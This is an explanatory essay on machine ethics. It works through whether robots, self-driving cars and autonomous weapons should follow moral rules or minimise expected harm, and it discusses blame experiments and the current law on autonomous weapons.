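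Suppose that a designer is 60 per cent confident in consequentialism and 40 per cent confident in the deontological view on which a killing counts as heavily as 20 deaths. Her robot will face the surgeon's choice. Killing the visitor scores 5 − 1 = 4 on the first theory and 5 − 20 = −15 on the second, while sparing him scores 0 on both. The expected score of killing is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−15) = −3.6, so she should program the robot to spare him. Like Jill with her three drugs, she should not simply follow her best guess, which here is consequentialism. She would have to be about 79 per cent sure of consequentialism before killing had the higher expected score.

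The calculation assumes that value can be measured in the same units under both theories, which is hard to defend. If the deontologist treats the constraint as absolute, there may be no sensible number to assign to violating it, and an infinite number would decide the matter however unlikely the designer thought the theory was to be true.

The designer may also be unsure whether the machine is a moral agent. This question is partly factual, such as whether the machine has experiences, and partly philosophical, since Semler denies that agency requires them. The answer has limited bearing on the designer's own duties, because the constraint applies to her either way. But if the machine might be an agent, she has a further reason not to build it to kill, since she might be creating something that will itself do wrong.

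### When a consequentialist would install a rule

Even a designer who is certain that consequentialism is true and that her robot has no duties needs to know how far to trust the robot's information. Suppose the robot reports that killing one person will save five, and the report is right with probability *p*. Acting on it saves 5*p* − 1 lives on average. Each such act may also do wider harm *c*, counted in lives, for instance because frightened patients stay away from hospitals. The gain is then 5*p* − 1 − *c*.

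| Probability that the report is right (*p*) | Wider cost (*c*) | Average gain in lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 |

Killing is expected to do more good than harm only if *p* is greater than (1 + *c*)/5. If there is no wider harm, the threshold is 20 per cent. It rises to 60 per cent if the wider harm is equivalent to losing two lives, and if the harm is equivalent to losing four or more, even a perfectly reliable report would not justify killing.

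The probability that a report is right can be far lower than the machine's general accuracy suggests. Suppose that a genuine case arises once in a million admissions, and that the robot never misses one but raises a false alarm once in 100,000. A million admissions would then produce one true report and about ten false ones, so *p* is about 0.09. Acting on every report would lose more than half a life each time on average, before counting any wider harm. Telling the robot to calculate the gain would not help if it assumed each report was 90 per cent reliable.

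A consequentialist could therefore give the robot the rule "never kill a patient" as its decision procedure, while judging the rule by its results. Some of the wider harm might occur even if the robot never killed anyone, since patients who knew it was programmed to kill in some cases might avoid the hospital, just as the police robots might deter kidnappers. But if the reports were right 90 per cent of the time and there were no wider harm, the rule would lead to an average of 3.5 more deaths per report. A consequentialist would then want to replace it, but a deontologist who thinks that constraints bind designers might not.

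## Should self-driving cars and autonomous weapons follow rules or weigh outcomes?

"When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing" is about robots in general. According to The Philosophers' Magazine, the chapter is in the part of *Robot Ethics 2.0* on sex and war, not the part on autonomous vehicles. It does suggest that respecting rights will very rarely conflict with getting the best result on the road, so vehicle programmers may often ignore constraints. The crash below is an invented example of such a conflict, and the verdicts on it are inferred from the chapter's theses.

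### One crash, two programs

A self-driving car comes round a bend and detects two people in the road, too close for it to stop. If it brakes and stays on course, there is a 0.6 chance that it kills both and a 0.4 chance that both get clear. If it swerves onto the pavement, it has a 0.9 chance of killing a bystander.

| Program | What the car does | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected deaths | Swerves | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
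| Never steer into a bystander | Stays on course | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |

If constraints do not bind robots, swerving is the better option for the car, given its evidence. Staying on course would be worse but not wrong, because the car is not a moral agent.

What the car objectively ought to do depends on what would actually happen. If the two chances are independent, swerving turns out worse in 36 per cent of such crashes (0.4 × 0.9), those in which the two people would have got clear and the bystander dies. Staying on course turns out worse in 60 per cent. So a car that always does what it subjectively ought to do will quite often kill someone unnecessarily, and everyone will be able to see this afterwards.

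The designer is a moral agent, so constraints still bind her. In 1,000 such crashes, the harm-minimising program would kill about 900 people and the rule-following program about 1,200. But all 900 would be bystanders who would have been safe if the car had stayed on course. If the constraint applies to her at full strength, saving a net 300 lives does not justify aiming the car at those bystanders. She could also decide not to build the car, so she doesn't have to install the rule.

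A deontologist might still let the designer install the harm-minimiser, because the car endangers people whichever way it goes. The driver of the runaway tram in Philippa Foot's original trolley case must steer towards either five people or one, and Foot thought he should steer towards the one. The constraint applies more clearly if a runaway lorry threatens the two people and the car could block it only by driving over the bystander. The car would then be killing someone to prevent deaths it would not have caused.

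In *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, Nyholm (2018) warns against relying heavily on trolley cases because they leave out most of what matters in real traffic, including who is responsible. They also assume that the outcome of each option is known, whereas programmers have to assess risks. In the crash above, swerving leads to fewer expected deaths only if the chance of killing the two people in the road is above 0.45. A car that estimated this chance at 0.6 when the evidence supported 0.4 would swerve when it should have stayed on course.

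### Writing a rule as a cost

A programmer can make a car comply with a moral rule without coding the rule itself. Talbot's 2021 paper on consequentializing, which means recasting a moral rule as a ranking of outcomes, helps explain why, though the paper is not about machines.

Suppose the car picks the path with the lowest total penalty, and each death normally carries a penalty of 1. The programmer can instead assign a penalty of *w* to killing a bystander by swerving. Swerving then has a penalty of 0.9*w* and staying on course has a penalty of 1.2, so the car stays on course whenever *w* is greater than 4/3. If *w* is 20, the car swerves only when more than 30 people are in the road with the same 0.6 chance of dying. A deontologist who thinks that constraints may be broken when enough lives are at stake might want the car to behave this way.

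An absolute rule is harder to write. If *w* were infinite, a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting a bystander would outweigh any number of deaths in the road. The programmer therefore has to choose a probability below which the rule doesn't apply. If she chooses 1 per cent rather than 10 per cent, she is deciding how much risk to bystanders is acceptable to save other people, so she is still weighing outcomes.

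The two approaches still differ in which deaths carry an extra penalty. Suppose that two other cars are each about to swerve and kill a bystander, and our car can stop them both only by swerving and killing a third bystander. If a death caused by any car's swerving carries a penalty of 20, our car should swerve, because the total penalty is 20 if it does and 40 if it doesn't. If only its own swerving carries the extra penalty, it should not swerve, because the other two deaths add up to a penalty of just 2. To reproduce a constraint, the programmer has to apply the extra penalty only to what the car itself does. The chapter's view of robots gives her no reason to do that, although her own duties might.

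Talbot's paper is about moral dilemmas, in which everything a person can do is wrong. These are awkward to consequentialize because at least one available option is always as good as any other, and so seems to be right. His title, "Why Impossible Options Are Better", suggests ranking options that nobody can take above the available ones. For the car, stopping dead within a metre would be such an option. Ranking it first would not change how the car steers, but it could show the manufacturer the benefit of taking the bend slowly enough to stop. The best available option results in 0.9 expected deaths and the impossible one in none, so the slower speed would have prevented 0.9 expected deaths.

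### Weapons and acting for the right reasons

An autonomous weapon, unlike a self-driving car, can kill without anything having gone wrong. In 2015, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued that this would be troubling even if the weapon's decisions were as good as a human soldier's, because people who kill in war should do so for the right reasons and a robot cannot act for reasons at all.

They compare the robot to a sociopathic soldier. He takes no pleasure in killing, but he never sees harm to others as a reason against an act. Many people would be uneasy about sending him to fight when an ordinary soldier could go instead, even if both would kill the same people.

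This seems to conflict with the later chapter's view that a robot should be judged only by its results. The two are consistent if the complaint is against the commander who sends the robot, since the chapter also holds that people may be wrong to create a robot that does nothing wrong itself.

The argument might also rule out self-driving cars. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, quotes a remark from the 2015 paper that such cars would probably have to "make life and death decisions". The cars would not make these decisions for the right reasons either. Purves and his co-authors could answer that intentional killing needs a special justification, but then their objection depends on the weapon's purpose as well as its inability to act for reasons.

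Nyholm's account suggests another reply. He thinks today's cars and military robots exercise a kind of agency, but as junior partners of the people who start, supervise and manage them. If he is right, the reasons that matter may be the commander's. A commander who sends a robot to stop a massacre has a good reason, just as she would if she fired a missile. This reply works less well when the robot picks its targets weeks later, in circumstances she never considered.

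Zac Cogley, writing in The Gradient, thinks engineers could make the robot itself sensitive to moral considerations. He proposes "machine guilt", an internal state that represents an action as wrong and leads the robot to revise how it assesses similar actions. Human criticism would trigger this state, and the robot would not have to feel anything. Machine guilt might well prevent war crimes, but it would probably not satisfy Purves and his co-authors, because the robot would still not care about the prisoners it spared, just as a sociopath who learned from reprimands to spare them would not.

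Purves and Jenkins, who co-wrote the chapter, later raised a different objection with Skerker. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, the three suggest that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human combatants. On this view, the duty again belongs to a human, because a commander who uses a robot to kill soldiers breaks a kind of contract between them, however carefully the robot chooses its targets. But soldiers may not accept any such terms, and they may not prefer to be killed by a human.

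Deontologists need not oppose these weapons. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) defend some of them without appealing to consequentialism. They argue that the crucial question is whether the weapons redistribute risk fairly. For instance, replacing a patrol with a robot that makes more mistakes moves danger from soldiers to civilians, while a robot that makes fewer mistakes could leave both groups safer.

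### Different principles for cars, weapons and people

Linda Eggert, who described the problem of agency without duties, argues that designers should not simply copy the principles that apply to people. She thinks the same principles govern when a person may harm others in traffic and in war, but that cars should minimise overall harm and weapons should attack only people who are liable to attack. People are liable if they have lost their right not to be harmed, for example by posing an unjust threat. The principles for cars and weapons would therefore differ from each other and from those for people, which Eggert calls "Double Divergence".

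Her argument about cars starts from partiality. A woman driving alone does not have to steer into a wall and die to save five strangers. But governments have to treat all citizens' lives as equally valuable, so they might have to forbid a self-driving car to favour her, even though she may favour herself when she is driving.

In a 2016 study by Bonnefon and colleagues, which Nyholm discusses, people tended to want other people's cars to minimise harm but their own cars to protect them. That year, a Mercedes representative said the company's self-driving cars would always put their occupants first, but he retracted the statement after an outcry.

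The argument about weapons is less convincing. Eggert points out that fear, pressure or poor information often partly excuses soldiers who kill innocent people. Nothing similar excuses a robot, so she concludes that the principles for weapons must be considerably stricter. But a soldier who needs an excuse has done something wrong, so the same principle could forbid the killing in both cases. Self-defence would be a better basis for stricter principles. A soldier may sometimes shoot at an apparent attacker because his own life is in danger, while a robot that holds its fire risks only its own destruction.

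A critic could also say that cars and weapons need different instructions only because they operate in different situations. The same principle, "do not harm people who are not liable, except to prevent much greater harm", would lead to different programs for a motorway, where hardly anyone is liable, and for a battlefield.

Eggert's stricter rules for weapons are compatible with the chapter's claim that robots are free from constraints. Her rules concern what people should program a weapon to do, and the chapter allows that people have duties the weapon lacks.

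### How people judge a robot that sacrifices one to save four

The psychologist Bertram Malle, the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz and their colleagues tested whether ordinary people hold robots to different standards than humans. In their story, a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and is about to hit a wall. Either a repairman or an advanced repair robot can switch it to a side rail, where it will kill one miner. Participants read that the agent did or did not switch the train, then said whether this was morally wrong and rated how much blame the agent deserved, from none to the maximum.

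Scheutz and Malle report in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* that 49 per cent of participants in a 2015 experiment thought it wrong for the human to switch the train, and 15 per cent thought it wrong for him not to. For the robot, the figures were 13 and 30 per cent.

In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz report three further experiments that added drawings of the agents, with 633, 941 and 423 online participants. The table gives average blame in the 2015 experiment and in the later conditions that compared a human with either a mechanical-looking robot or a robot described only in words.

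| Experiment | Human acts | Human does nothing | Robot acts | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 60 | 12 | 40 | 29 |
| First follow-up, with drawings | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Third follow-up, text only | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Third follow-up, with drawings | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |

The effect is fragile. It appeared in the first follow-up only when the wording did not emphasise the victim, and it did not replicate in the second. In the third, the effect with drawings fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not appear reliably in judgments of wrongness in any of the three. The effect disappeared when the drawing showed a humanoid robot, even though the description was the same.

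Scheutz and Malle found no difference in how people judged the human and the robot when the single miner's death was a means of saving the others. The 199 participants read a version in which hitting him slows the train. Whether they were judging the human or the robot, 36 per cent thought it wrong to act and 16 per cent thought it wrong not to. This version is the most like the surgeon's case, so people may be least willing to exempt a robot from the constraint that the chapter says does not bind it. But the new story also stressed the lives saved, which makes the results harder to compare with those from 2015.

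Between 23 and about 36 per cent of participants in the three follow-ups rejected the idea of blaming an artificial agent. They seem to agree with the chapter that robots are not moral agents. But in the first follow-up, the difference between human and robot remained when Malle and Scheutz excluded these participants. The remaining participants apparently treated the robot as an agent with different obligations, which is not the chapter's reason for exempting it.

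Other research is mixed. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 experiments, from which the researchers concluded that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by intentions. But in eight experiments with 3,752 participants, reported in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, people judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident, so a car that only counted deaths would not meet their expectations.

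### What the law requires

Existing law combines rules with weighing. Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires a driverless car's accident-avoidance system to put human life first and forbids it to weigh lives by personal characteristics, but does not say whether the car may endanger one person to spare two. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilians and also requires commanders to weigh incidental civilian harm against military advantage. No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Halfway through a November 2026 conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the conference works by consensus, and Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*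 that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding or what it would prohibit.
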